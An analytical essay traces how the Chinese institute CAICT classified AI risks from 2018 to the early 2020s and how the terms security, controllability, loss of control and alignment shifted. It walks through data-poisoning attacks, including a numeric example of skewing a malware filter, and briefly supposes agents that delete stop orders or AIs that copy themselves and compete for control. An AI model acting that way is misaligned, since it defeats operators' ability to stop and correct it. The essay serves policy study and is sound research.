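# How CAICT's categories of AI risk changed from 2018 to 2025

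## What CAICT is and how its risk categories can be compared

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It advises the ministry, helps draft policies and technical standards, and tests products for companies. Since 2018 it has published white papers and reports that sort AI risks into categories, and these categories have changed a good deal. The 2018 list began with network security, data security and algorithm security. The risks in the report dated 2025, which CAICT published in January 2026, include those of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks by using other software) and failures of "value alignment".

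Between 2018 and 2025, CAICT began using the language of loss of control, the worry that an AI system will stop behaving as people intended or that people will no longer be able to direct it. It is easier to find these terms in CAICT's publications than to tell what CAICT meant by them and whether they came with a definition, evidence, a test or an obligation. The answer depends partly on who writes under CAICT's name and what its publications can require. It also depends on four Chinese words, each with more than one meaning.

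### The institute, its ministry and the force of its papers

CAICT dates from 1957, according to its profile on the site of GSA, a telecoms trade body, and people in the industry still sometimes use its old name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research. Its service brochure for prospective clients, *产品服务导册* (2021), describes it as a public research institution directly under MIIT (工业和信息化部直属科研事业单位). The brochure also claims that CAICT has played a leading part in supporting the drafting of 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013. Outsiders describe much the same role. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, notes that CAICT experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and sit on working groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards.

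CAICT's white papers (白皮书), blue books (蓝皮书) and research reports (研究报告) all offer advice to government and guidance to industry, and none of them is law. China's binding AI rules come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. MIIT co-signs them and does much of the technical work behind them through subordinate bodies such as CAICT, as Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy. The term "white paper" can mislead, since in Britain and elsewhere it often means a government's statement of intended policy. Digital Policy Alert, for example, wrongly records CAICT's 2021 white paper on trustworthy artificial intelligence as a "design requirement" that China's central government "adopted". The preface to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (AI Risk Governance Report, 2024) asks readers to criticise and correct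 the report, which a regulator would be unlikely to ask of the companies it regulates.

CAICT's white papers can matter even without legal force, and CAICT may have several reasons for writing them. DigiChina reads them partly as a guide to how CAICT and MIIT see a technology, and partly as MIIT's bid for a role in a field where several state bodies compete. Carnegie Endowment (2022) identifies tools for measuring and testing AI systems as CAICT's distinctive contribution. CAICT also sells such services, and its 2021 brochure offers evaluations of "trustworthy AI" alongside consulting on standards and industrial planning. A risk category may therefore enter a CAICT document because CAICT thinks the danger has grown, because MIIT wants a role in addressing it, or because CAICT has a test for it. More than one of these reasons can apply, and a document's wording seldom shows which.

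### AIIA, the alliance through which CAICT reaches companies

Much of CAICT's work with companies runs through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA, 中国人工智能产业发展联盟), an industry body founded in October 2017. Accounts differ slightly on who led the founding. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, name four state bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and CAC. The introduction to New America's *Translation* (2019) of a draft AIIA pledge names CAICT, based on AIIA's own website. The accounts could both be right if the four bodies sponsored the alliance and CAICT organised it.

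CAICT's hold on the alliance is clearer today. CAICT is AIIA's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general, according to a July 2025 CAICT announcement reposted by the security news site Secrss as *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). Luong and Arnold counted 511 companies among the 567 members on a March 2020 list, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies together held nearly half of the vice-chair seats. A former MIIT vice minister chairs the strategic committee, according to an account of a February 2026 plenary meeting by SESEC (2026), a European standards office in China. New America's translators described AIIA as "pseudo-official", while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats it as part of CAICT.

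AIIA is important to the history of risk categories because it helps put them into practice. Its working groups publish their own white papers, and in December 2024 it released safety commitments that 17 Chinese AI companies signed. CAICT presents such commitments as industry self-regulation.

### One name, several departments

CAICT includes several institutes with different specialisms. The bibliography of a Chinese book, *人工智能安全(精装版)* ("Artificial Intelligence Security"), credits CAICT's Security Research Institute (安全研究所) with the AI Security White Paper of September 2018 and the AI Security Framework of December 2020. The cover of the December 2024 risk report names the AI Research Institute (人工智能研究所) instead. The attribution of the two earlier documents is secondhand, and the excerpts of the 2018 paper translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) identify its authors only as "the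 project team".

CAICT wrote the 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI with a research lab of the e-commerce company JD. The 2025 report has four authors, who are affiliated with CAICT, AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to Jeffrey Ding's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of his translation newsletter ChinAI. A staff member in the AI Research Institute's Department of Safety and Governance also heads the governance group of AIIA's safety committee, according to *Naying Hu*, a speaker profile from AI Standards Hub. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that CAICT's Technology Ethics Research Center plans a new service centre to carry out AI ethics reviews and advise companies.

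The 2021 brochure shows that these departments may approach AI differently, with one side focused on developing an industry and the other on defending systems. It lists artificial intelligence under "new-generation information technology and industry", with trustworthiness evaluations, policy research and industrial planning. It also lists "AI security" under "network and digital security", where CAICT offers to test products that involve deepfakes, voice recognition and face recognition. CAICT describes its wider security work as support for industry supervision and national security.

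If network security heads a list of risks in one year and stands much lower a few years later, CAICT may have come to worry less about networks, or security specialists may have written the first list and AI specialists the second. The documents also differ in purpose. The 2018 white paper urged China to address AI security "at the national strategic level", whereas the 2024 report offers companies a routine for managing risk. If the bibliography is right, the same department produced the 2018 white paper and the 2020 framework. Between 2020 and 2024, both the department and the categories changed, so any claim that CAICT changed its mind in that period needs further support, such as a passage explaining why the list was redrawn.

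### Four words with more than one meaning

**安全 (security or safety).** Chinese uses one word for protection against attack and for freedom from harm. In the voluntary commitments that CAICT published in Chinese and English in July 2025, the translation varies with context. 基础设施安全 is translated as "infrastructure security" in a commitment on penetration tests and emergency response for hardware and software. 安全可靠性 is translated as "safety and reliability" in a passage on how well a large model performs in medicine, finance or law. 安全团队, the teams that companies promise to set up, are called "security and safety teams". Content security (内容安全) is CAC's term for its concern with the political risks of what a system produces or spreads.

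For this reason, English titles are a poor guide. DigiChina's October 2018 profile mentions a CAICT white paper on "AI safety and ethics". Four months later, DigiChina translated a white paper, probably the same one, under the title "AI Security White Paper". If so, the Chinese wording had not changed. Ding avoids the choice by writing "safety/security" throughout.

**可控 (controllable).** The word has at least three senses in these documents, and only one of them concerns people's power over a machine.

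- In the 2018 white paper the project team calls for "secure and controllable" development of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms, so as to end a foreign "stranglehold" on the foundations of Chinese AI. The thing under control is the supply chain.
- In the 2024 report CAICT wants companies to check their data, algorithms, software and infrastructure so that AI systems are "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). Here the word means that the system works dependably.
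- In AIIA's draft pledge of 2019, the article headed "secure/safe and controllable" (安全可控) requires that humans can supervise a system and promptly take it over. This is human control in the ordinary sense.

A looser use also appears in 2018, when the project team asks government to keep the impact of new technology on society "within the controllable range", which means little more than "manageable". Counting how often 可控 appears in each document would therefore be almost useless as a measure of concern about runaway machines. The AIIA article covers both dependable operation and human takeover in a few lines, so even a single passage may need splitting.

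The most useful guide to the term **失控 (loss of control)** is *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the entry, dated 28 December 2025. He finds no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese literature; writers usually define control and treat 失控 as its absence. He separates two dimensions. In one, a system cannot operate according to its set rules or people's wishes. In the other, people lose the ability to operate and manage the system.

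An AI system can depart from its rules without escaping human control, and the reverse is also possible. A warehouse robot that drives into a shelf has departed from its rules, but a worker can still switch it off. A trading program may do exactly what its designers specified, but too fast for anyone to intervene. CAICT's 2024 report describes the first kind of failure when it lists loss of control beside wrong decisions as something that may happen while a system runs. For the second kind, Li cites a state document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes a hypothetical AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and competes with humanity for control.

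Li's proposed definition applies if either a system fails to operate according to the goals people intended or people cannot effectively supervise its operation and intervene in it, which is broad enough to include an ordinary malfunction. He also suggests an analogy with international law, which has two tests for a state's control over armed groups. "Overall control" means organising, coordinating or planning a group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it, while "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. By this analogy, a company could have overall control of an AI agent without effective control of each of its actions.

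Li's finding that there is no established definition deserves some caution because it is one scholar's judgement about a large literature. His own entry quotes a definition of "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. He also includes a passage from the Framework 2.0 about loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that case, terrorists obtain the knowledge from a system that may be working normally, and society loses control over weapons. Still, if the general term was unsettled at the end of 2025, CAICT had no standard Chinese definition to borrow when it used 失控 a year earlier, so its meaning has to be inferred from the surrounding passage.

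**对齐 (alignment).** In the broad sense, alignment means making a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values. Ding's example from the 2025 report, "value alignment lapses" (价值对齐失效), uses this sense, and the report lists it among the unknown risks of fast-growing capabilities. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for training a model to give acceptable answers. A developer who says that a chatbot has had "safety alignment" (安全对齐) may mean only that it now refuses to explain how to make a bomb. A model could refuse such requests and still pursue the wrong goal when it runs as an agent.

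A text can also express the idea of alignment without using the word 对齐. In 2018 the project team wanted to "improve the consistency of AI with human values", which is close to alignment in substance. English translations can use "misalignment" where the Chinese does not use 对齐, so searching them for that word can produce false matches. For example, the English half of the Tsinghua glossary gives "objective-function misalignment" for 目标函数失配, a mismatch in the goal that the system pursues.

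### Four questions for each document

Since the words settle so little by themselves, each CAICT document calls for the same four questions:

1. Does CAICT speak in its own voice, or does it report what others have said?
2. Is the risk a category of its own, with a heading or a place in the classification, or a mention under something else?
3. Do the authors explain how the harm would come about, or give evidence that it has?
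4. Does a test, a threshold or a duty follow?

An invented sentence shows how they work: "Experts abroad have warned that AI agents may go out of control (失控), and companies should strengthen monitoring."

The sentence reports a warning from foreign experts about loss of control, then adds CAICT's own recommendation. Repeating the warning is some evidence that CAICT is paying attention to the risk, but it is not an endorsement. Quoting the sentence as "CAICT warns of loss of control" would wrongly attribute the experts' warning to CAICT.

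Whether a risk counts as a category depends on where a CAICT document mentions it. A sentence about loss of control would be evidence of a separate category if it appeared under the heading "loss-of-control risk", in a list beside data risk and model risk. The same sentence in the middle of a paragraph on software faults would be an example of an older category.

The sentence contains no mechanism or evidence. "Out of control" could mean that an agent ignores its instructions or that its operators cannot stop it, and the sentence doesn't explain how either would happen. A more useful version would be "An agent with permission to edit its own task list may delete the order to stop, as it did in 4 of 50 trials." This includes a cause and a result, and someone could repeat the trials.

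"Companies should strengthen monitoring" is worded as a duty but does not specify what to measure, how much is enough or what happens if a company does nothing. A usable rule would be more like "do not release an agent that ignores a stop command more than once in 1,000 trials". If that rule appeared only in a CAICT report, it would still be advice. It would become binding if a regulator adopted it or a company accepted it in a contract. Signing an AIIA commitment would add a public promise without the force of law.

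## 2018 and 2019: six risks that began with network security

CAICT's AI Security White Paper (人工智能安全白皮书) of September 2018 divides the risks of AI into six categories: network, data, algorithm, information, societal and national security. The project team called the first four, taken together, cyberspace security. The white paper covers societal and national security mainly as areas to which problems in cyberspace can spread. None of the six categories covers AI escaping human control. The project team knew of that concern, since they mention Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the Asilomar Principles early in the paper.

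### From cyberspace to society and the state

In DigiChina's translation, the project team gives two reasons why AI creates security risks. The first is that the technology is immature, so people often cannot explain an algorithm's output, and the output depends heavily on the training data. The second is that people can use AI maliciously. The six categories apply these reasons to different targets.

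| Category | What the project team put in it |
|---|---|
| Network security (网络安全) | Vulnerabilities and backdoors in network infrastructure and in learning frameworks, the software libraries with which developers build AI models; wider network risks from malicious use of AI |
| Data security (数据安全) | Biased training data, unauthorised tampering, disclosure of private data |
| Algorithm security (算法安全) | Faulty design and decisions, "black-box" algorithms, defects in models |
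| Information security (信息安全) | AI in the spread of information; content security in smart products and applications |
| Societal security | Structural unemployment, with effects on ethics and morality and possibly on personal safety |
| National security | Risks to the military and the political system from AI in military operations and public opinion |

The team explained in a single sentence how AI's risks in cyberspace reach society and the state. Because AI is merging with the real economy, they wrote, these risks will pass "more directly" to society, the economy and national politics. This reasoning works for backdoors. A backdoor in a photo app exposes someone's pictures, but one in a driverless car's software can kill a passenger. The list also includes unemployment, which the reasoning explains less well. If a factory replaces its welders with robots that do the job perfectly, the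 welders are out of work although nothing has gone wrong in cyberspace.

The categories also overlap, because some are based on which part of a system is faulty and others on who gets hurt. If someone tampers with a driverless car's training data and the car hits a pedestrian, the accident belongs under data, algorithm and societal security. CAICT's AI Data Security White Paper (人工智能数据安全白皮书) of August 2019 described the 2018 scheme slightly differently, as four "risks" (风险) to network, data, algorithm and information security, together with "challenges" (挑战) to national politics, the military and social security.

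The national-security framing is clearly modeled on state policy. In its 2017 plan for a new generation of AI, the State Council, China's cabinet, described national security and international competition as increasingly complex and called for a global outlook that treated AI development as a matter of national strategy. The project team opened its recommendations with almost the same sentence but replaced AI development with AI security, giving it the same strategic rank.

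### AI as a security tool

The project team's definition of AI security covers both protection from AI and the "deep application" of AI in cybersecurity and public safety. The team listed six such applications alongside the six risks: network protection, data management, information censorship (信息审查), intelligent security systems (智能安防), financial risk control and public opinion monitoring (舆情监测). In censorship, AI helps staff review large volumes of harmful content quickly. In opinion monitoring, it strengthens the state's ability to follow what people say online, which the team saw as a way to improve "social governance" and ensure national security.

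The framework classifies AI that disturbs public opinion as a national security risk and AI that monitors public opinion as a security application. It includes a censorship tool because 安全 here also covers the security of the political order.

By 2019 CAICT was building tools of this kind as well as recommending them. It had trained a model on its own samples to detect pornography, terrorism, violence and other illegal content, and claimed an accuracy above 97% at 110 times the speed of older methods. It also reported that Baidu had dealt with 14.54 billion harmful items in the first half of 2018, just over half of them pornographic or vulgar. CAICT placed these examples next to a British Home Office tool that finds terrorist propaganda, so it evidently regarded automated content control as normal practice in many countries. The accuracy figures are hard to compare because they come without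 a description of the test data.

In 2019 CAICT wrote that China's work on AI data security leaned towards using AI for security, while research and tools for preventing AI's own data risks lagged behind. It had made a related complaint in 2018, that research on AI security trailed research on AI applications.

### A "controllable" supply of chips and algorithms

The management part of the 2018 framework has six elements: laws and policies, standards, technical methods, security assessments, trained staff and a "controllable ecology" (可控生态). The project team explained the last as researching the bottlenecks in China's AI industry and strengthening the industry's ability to guide itself.

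The industrial meaning is clearer in the recommendations, where the team described China's AI industry as an inverted triangle, "heavy on applications, light on foundations". Chinese companies could build products for face recognition or speech, but much of the underlying technology came from abroad. The team therefore called for "secure and controllable" technology, though not for complete self-sufficiency. It wanted China to import more technology and cooperate with foreign partners while learning to improve on what it had bought, and to draw up a roadmap that combined both.

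Learning frameworks raised both supply and security concerns. In 2019 CAICT pointed out that developers around the world rely on open-source frameworks from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. These frameworks bundle many third-party packages that nobody has tested strictly. Security teams at the Chinese companies 360 and Tencent had repeatedly found vulnerabilities in the widely used frameworks TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch, and in the packages they depend on. An attacker could use such a vulnerability to alter or steal an AI system's data. CAICT recommended that China improve its own open-source frameworks and build data protection into them.

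This argument combines two problems that need different remedies. A domestic framework protects Chinese developers if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Protection against attackers has to come from the built-in safeguards and testing, since being made in China does not give a framework fewer bugs.

A broader political formula was also in use by 2019. TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) opens with Xi Jinping's instruction, at a Politburo study session, to ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable. CAICT's recommendations of August 2019 begin with the same three words (安全、可靠、可控), applied to AI data. CAICT doesn't credit Xi in that passage, but an institute under a ministry is unlikely to have chosen the same phrase by chance. The formula doesn't specify which sense of "controllable" is meant, which probably made it easy to adopt.

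### Asilomar and human values, outside the six risks

Near the start of the 2018 white paper, the project team says that people have long asked how to make AI more secure and ethical, from Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to the 23 Asilomar Principles of 2017, whose release involved Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Both are well-known symbols of the fear of runaway machines. The *Asilomar AI Principles* are a set of aims for AI research and policy. The first, which concerns control, is that research should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". A bilingual version on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website makes this concern more explicit by translating "undirected intelligence" as intelligence that is not under human control (不受(人类)控制的智能).

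The project team took up none of this. They treated the principles as part of a history of public concern, then turned to the present, where they attributed the problems to AI's immaturity and to malicious people. This is almost the reverse of the fear behind Asilomar. People who worry about losing control of AI expect the danger to grow as systems become more capable, but a fault that comes from immaturity should shrink as engineers improve the technology. In the section on international cooperation, the team even recommended that China and its partners do joint research to promote "a move from specialized intelligence toward general intelligence", the kind of AI that most worries people who fear a loss of control.

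Other passages suggest the same thing. The team called AI "inherently neutral" and attributed the danger to people who misuse it, for example in online fraud. They also wanted to guide public opinion after accidents with driverless cars and robots, to reduce "social anxiety" and leave the industry room to develop. That advice concerned ordinary accidents, but a heading on machines beyond human control would have fit poorly with it.

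The recommendations do address values. The team asked government, universities and companies to set up research institutions for AI ethics and to write norms that would constrain the aims of AI research and how designers and developers behave. In the same passage, they proposed aligning AI more closely with human values, avoiding an arms race between countries and sharing the prosperity AI creates across society. The Asilomar Principles plausibly influenced this passage, since they also list questions for researchers about robustness and sharing the gains of automation, but the team did not give a source.

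CAICT makes the recommendation in its own voice, so it is stronger evidence of interest than the passing mention of Hawking and Musk. But CAICT only asked for ethical norms. It did not explain how a system might come to act against human values, or how an engineer could tell when a system was consistent enough with them. It also did not connect the arms race to a loss of human control over weapons.

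In its 2018 technical recommendations, the team said that deep learning was not robust, produced outputs that nobody could explain and adapted poorly to uncertain environments. They asked for clearer legal liability, standards for algorithms and decision models, and a public platform where third parties could test AI products. The tests were meant to find defects and security weaknesses, and the team planned to build libraries of test samples for them. Explainability, reliability and clear responsibility reappeared in 2021 as principles of trustworthy AI.

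CAICT cited the Asilomar Principles again in 2019, but even more narrowly. It noted that nearly 4,000 experts, including Hawking and Musk, had signed them, then cited only the principles on privacy, so control now meant a person's power over data. Under these principles, people should be able to access, manage and control the data they generate, and the use of personal data should not reduce their freedom.

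### One risk becomes eleven

The AI Data Security White Paper takes the second of the 2018 categories and expands it into a framework of its own. CAICT's Security Research Institute wrote it, with acknowledged help from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and NetEase among others. In 2018 data security had covered bias, tampering and the disclosure of private data. CAICT now listed eleven items in three groups:

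- **Risks that AI systems face:** contaminated training data, abnormal data during operation, reconstruction of a model's data by attackers, and flaws in open-source frameworks.
- **Risks that the use of AI causes:** excessive collection of personal data, bias and discrimination, abuse of data, AI-assisted data theft, and deepfakes.
- **Governance problems that AI makes worse:** disputes over who owns data, and illegal transfers of data across borders.

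The increase from three items to eleven is partly relabelling, so it overstates the rise in concern. Framework vulnerabilities and AI-assisted attacks had come under network security in 2018. Deepfakes, which CAICT now listed as "data deep forgery" (数据深度伪造), would have fitted under information security. Nearly every AI system learns from data or produces it, so a department that specialises in data security can classify almost any AI problem as a data security problem. The grouping was a more substantial change. It separated problems inside a system from the effects of its use on others, much like CAICT's later distinction between inherent risk (内生安全) and derived risk (衍生安全).

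The first risk on CAICT's list is contaminated training data. The attack, known as data poisoning, has two forms. In model skewing (模型偏斜), an attacker adds disguised samples to the training set to move the boundary a classifier uses to separate classes. CAICT's example is a classifier that learns to label a particular malicious program as harmless.

Suppose a filter gives every program a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The 100 harmless programs in its training set average 2 and the malicious ones average 8, so the filter blocks any program that scores above the midpoint, 5. An attacker has a malicious program that scores 5.5, and the filter blocks it. The attacker then adds 50 programs that score 8 to the training set, all labelled harmless. The average of the "harmless" group rises to (100 × 2 + 50 × 8) / 150 = 4, and the midpoint rises to (4 + 8) / 2 = 6. After retraining, the filter lets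 the attacker's program through, even though the attacker never changed the filter's code.

The other form, misleading feedback (反馈误导), targets systems that keep learning from their users. Attackers inject disguised data through the feedback channel to push the model towards wrong judgements. For instance, a group of spammers might report their own messages as "not spam" thousands of times.

CAICT expected the danger from poisoned data to grow because medicine, transport and finance urgently needed new training sets, and attackers could tamper with each new set. Poisoned data could make a driverless car break traffic rules or crash. In the military, disguised information could induce an autonomous weapon to start up or attack, with "devastating" (毁灭性) risk. This is the 2019 white paper's closest example to a machine out of control, and CAICT classified it as contamination of training data.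 A human enemy causes the harm, and the remedy is to protect the data. CAICT did not discuss whether a commander could stop the weapon once it had started, as a concern with human control would require.

The evidence for the eleven items is uneven. CAICT cited no actual case of poisoning, and the car and the weapon are hypothetical. For abnormal data during operation, it cited two real cases. Researchers in Leuven used a printed pattern to hide from an AI surveillance system in April 2019, and a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against the sky, with fatal results. For excessive collection, it cited a Chinese face-recognition company that had leaked 6.8 million records on more than 2.5 million people. For data theft, it cited a 2017 Zhejiang police case in which criminals used machines to read image captchas with more than 95% accuracy. The documented harms mostly involved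 privacy, fraud and accidents, which may help explain why the recommendations concentrate on data collection, discrimination, misuse and deepfakes. CAICT proposed laws, inspections and a platform for testing AI data security, but it did not specify how much poisoning a product must withstand.

### Chinese standards papers from the same years

Two other Chinese white papers from these years also have no category for loss of control. The White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization of January 2018, which more than 30 organisations wrote under the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), comes closer to the idea than CAICT did. In DigiChina's translation, it warns that an AI system, once started, no longer needs a controller's instructions, that its decisions may have unforeseen consequences, and that its design goals must therefore agree with the interests and ethics of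 most humans. But it discusses this under a general heading on safety, beside ethics and privacy, and does not name it as a separate risk. The 2019 white paper from TC260 has headings for new attacks, for hidden dangers in algorithm models, data, infrastructure and applications, and for the abuse of AI, but none for loss of control. The two papers are limited evidence of a national pattern, because CESI led the first and heads the list of institutions behind the second, and it belongs to MIIT, as CAICT does.

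The category already existed elsewhere in China. In a 2018 law paper, *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* ("Security Risks of AI Applications and Their Legal Control"), Zhang Min and Li Qian of Northwestern Polytechnical University divided the risks into three levels and put the threat to human security first, ahead of harm to social order and to individuals. They thought rising machine intelligence could overturn human security altogether. They proposed keeping AI in the legal position of a tool and sorting its uses into free, restricted and prohibited.

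## 2020 to 2022: from a list of hazards to trustworthy AI

CAICT's next major document on AI security, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework"; Wei Liang, Wei Wei et al., 2020), was a guide for companies that build or run AI. Published in December 2020, it set out security goals, levels of capability, technical measures and management rules. CAICT's Security Research Institute led the work under the direction of MIIT's network security bureau. Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the AI start-up RealAI (瑞莱智慧) and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part. "AI Security Framework" criticized companies for investing little in AI security and said that existing cybersecurity frameworks did not suit AI.

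### What the framework asks of companies

Wei and colleagues stopped using the six risks of 2018 as headings and instead arranged risks by the stages of a system's life cycle. They took the eight stages from an international standards project. For example, a bank planning a credit-scoring model might choose an unlawful aim. During design, it might use unbalanced data or a software library with a backdoor, and testing might miss either problem. Once the model is running, attackers might try to fool it or steal it. When the bank retires the model, careless deletion might expose customers' records. The stages show a company when to look for each problem, which the 2018 list did not.

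The capabilities are grouped into five levels, adapted from a scale for ordinary network security that Robert M. Lee, an analyst at the American training organisation SANS, published in 2015.

1. **Architecture security:** building protection into the system, for example by training it on adversarial samples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it.
2. **Passive defence:** adding detectors and filters around the system.
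3. **Active defence:** employing specialists who monitor the system and respond to incidents.
4. **Threat intelligence:** collecting and using information about possible attacks.
5. **Counterattack (反制进攻):** tracing attackers and taking legal action against them.

Each level builds on the one before, is harder to reach and brings less security for the money. According to the paper, existing technology could support only the first two, so more than half of the levels were aspirations. The scale also reflects its origin in network security, since the top two levels make sense only against a human opponent and no level deals specifically with a system that pursues the wrong goal without any attacker.

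The technical measures cover four parts of an AI application: the business process around it, the algorithm, the data and the software platform. Companies are also advised to appoint AI security staff in their business, research, legal and personnel departments and set up a body to supervise them. These recommendations were offered as a "useful reference", with no pass mark or penalty.

The framework had better evidence of attacks than CAICT had in 2019, when it cited no real case of data poisoning. It reported four attempts in 2017 and 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter by marking large amounts of spam as legitimate. It also cited 24 vulnerabilities that 360 had found in TensorFlow, and a demonstration in which Baidu's security team hid a vehicle from a self-driving system by sticking a printed pattern on the back of the vehicle. Both companies helped write the framework, which also lists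 RealAI's commercial product as an example of a tool for testing models. Firms that study attacks and sell defences were likely to fill a framework with attacks, though this doesn't make the findings false.

In CAICT's count of research papers, adversarial samples led with 17,370, followed by data poisoning with 13,100 and explainable models with 10,300. CAICT also listed eight "hot" technical fields in AI security, none of which concerned keeping a system under human control.

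### The word 失控 in a 2020 heading

Even so, the framework used the term 失控 (loss of control) four years before CAICT's AI Risk Governance Report. The term appears in three places and has a different scope in each.

A heading in the opening chapter warns of significant harm from "applications out of control" (应用失控) as industry embeds AI more deeply. The text below it covers damage to soil, sea and air from faulty or compromised systems in farming, chemicals and nuclear power, and injury or financial loss from driverless cars, drones, medical robots and financial software. It also includes forged videos of political leaders that could cause riots. These videos hardly fit the heading, because the software that makes them works as its user intends. Here 失控 refers to almost any serious harm that spreads from computers to the physical world or society.

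The passage on the framework's scope is narrower. Wei and colleagues limited the framework to inherent security (内生安全), which covers risks in AI infrastructure and in design and development, plus the loss of control over an application's "behaviour and decisions" that these risks directly cause. They left misuse to laws and regulators. This scope excludes the forged videos, although they later devote a whole section to detecting them. In the third passage, "behaviour out of control" (行为失控) is a type of incident, like a data leak, that a company's experts should investigate. Both passages concern a system that stops behaving as its developers intended.

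The framework comes closest to describing misalignment under design risks, where it warns that a design mistake can produce "uncontrollable behaviour that deviates from expectations" (偏离预期的不可控行为). It does not use the word 失控 (loss of control) there, and the word 对齐 (alignment) appears nowhere in the framework. In its example, a designer gives an algorithm the wrong objective function, the formula that scores how well it is doing, and the algorithm harms its surroundings while carrying out its task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues described the same problem using a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. The framework gives no source for its example, but Chinese specialists knew the paper, which appears in the bibliography of the book *人工智能安全(精装版)*.

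Wei and colleagues also asked for human control in the ordinary sense. One of their six security goals is for functions to be "reliable and controllable" (可靠可控), meaning that they should produce the expected results under specified conditions and always remain under a human operator's control. The measures include a "circuit breaker" (安全熔断). If a model's confidence in its output falls below a set threshold, the system returns the decision to a person or follows fixed rules. With a threshold of 90%, a driverless car that is only 60% sure what lies ahead would hand over control or pull to the side of the road. They also mention stop buttons in cars from Waymo and Baidu.

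A circuit breaker of this kind works only if the confidence score drops when the model is wrong. Attacks like Baidu's can defeat it because a detector that misses a vehicle may report an empty road with high confidence. A stop button doesn't depend on the confidence score, but someone has to notice the danger in time. The framework lets each company set the threshold and does not describe how to test whether a person can take over fast enough.

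In 2020, CAICT raised loss of control in its own voice, under a heading and with examples and some countermeasures. It used the term mainly to mean malfunction caused by attacks or bad engineering.

### Hazards become properties

In July 2021, CAICT presented a different vocabulary at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) came out in Chinese on 9 July, according to *Translation Snapshot*, a list from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET published an English translation that August. MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) called the white paper China's first high-profile one on trustworthy AI.

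The white paper still starts from hazards. In *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for*, He Wei (2021) reported from the conference that these included insecure algorithms, opaque models and biased decisions. CAICT also named unclear responsibility and the loss of privacy. It then listed qualities a good system should have to address these hazards, most of which were already among the six goals of the 2020 framework.

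| Hazard in the 2021 white paper | Nearest goal in the 2020 framework | Property in the 2021 white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure algorithms | Reliable and controllable functions | Reliable and controllable |
| Opaque models | Explainable behaviour | Transparent and explainable |
| Biased decisions | Fair decisions | Diverse and tolerant |
| Unclear responsibility | Traceable incidents | Clear responsibilities |
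| Loss of privacy | Secure and trustworthy data | Privacy protection |

The move from hazards to properties therefore began with CAICT's security specialists, at least seven months before the trustworthy AI white paper. Wei and colleagues said they took their goals from the AI ethics principles of the European Union, the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Google. CAICT and JD Explore Academy likewise appealed to a global consensus, citing the G20's 2019 AI principles, and wanted to turn abstract principles into technologies and products.

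Properties suit that aim better than hazards such as "algorithm security risk", because a company can advertise its product as reliable and explainable, and CAICT can offer to test the claim. The 2021 brochure already listed such evaluations.

The drawback is that some harms have no matching property. The 2020 framework had a sixth goal, lawful use, which is missing from the qualities in the 2021 preface. The five properties also have no obvious place for the unemployment, military risks and manipulation of public opinion on the 2018 list. These problems depend on what people do with AI, so an engineer can't remove them by improving one product.

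### What "controllable" meant in 2021

The 2021 preface refers to controllability in two ways. It first quotes Xi Jinping's political formula, which CAICT had echoed in 2019. It then lists controllability first among the qualities to achieve, but does not define it there. But control is not among the three "core issues of concern to all parties" that CAICT and JD name, which are stability, explainability and fairness. The closest of these is stability, which means that a system performs consistently despite disturbances.

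This suggests that "reliable and controllable" referred above all to robustness. The wider field supports this reading, since MacroPolo found that most work on trustworthy AI tries to ensure that systems do what people intend. The 2020 framework was more explicit about a human operator, although it too focused mainly on attacks.

A later presentation by a CAICT speaker used "loss of control" in an even more everyday sense. In March 2023, Wang Yuntao (2023) opened *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, his slides for a United Nations trade body, with recent bad news about AI. The first item was a media claim that "loss of control" had caused more than 90% of Tesla accidents, which raised doubts about driver-assistance systems. Drivers lose control of ordinary cars too, so the figure doesn't show that software caused the crashes. The list also included special glasses that RealAI had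 reportedly used to unlock 19 phones, deepfakes, and breaches of privacy. Wang used loss of control as one of several reasons why consumers might distrust AI.

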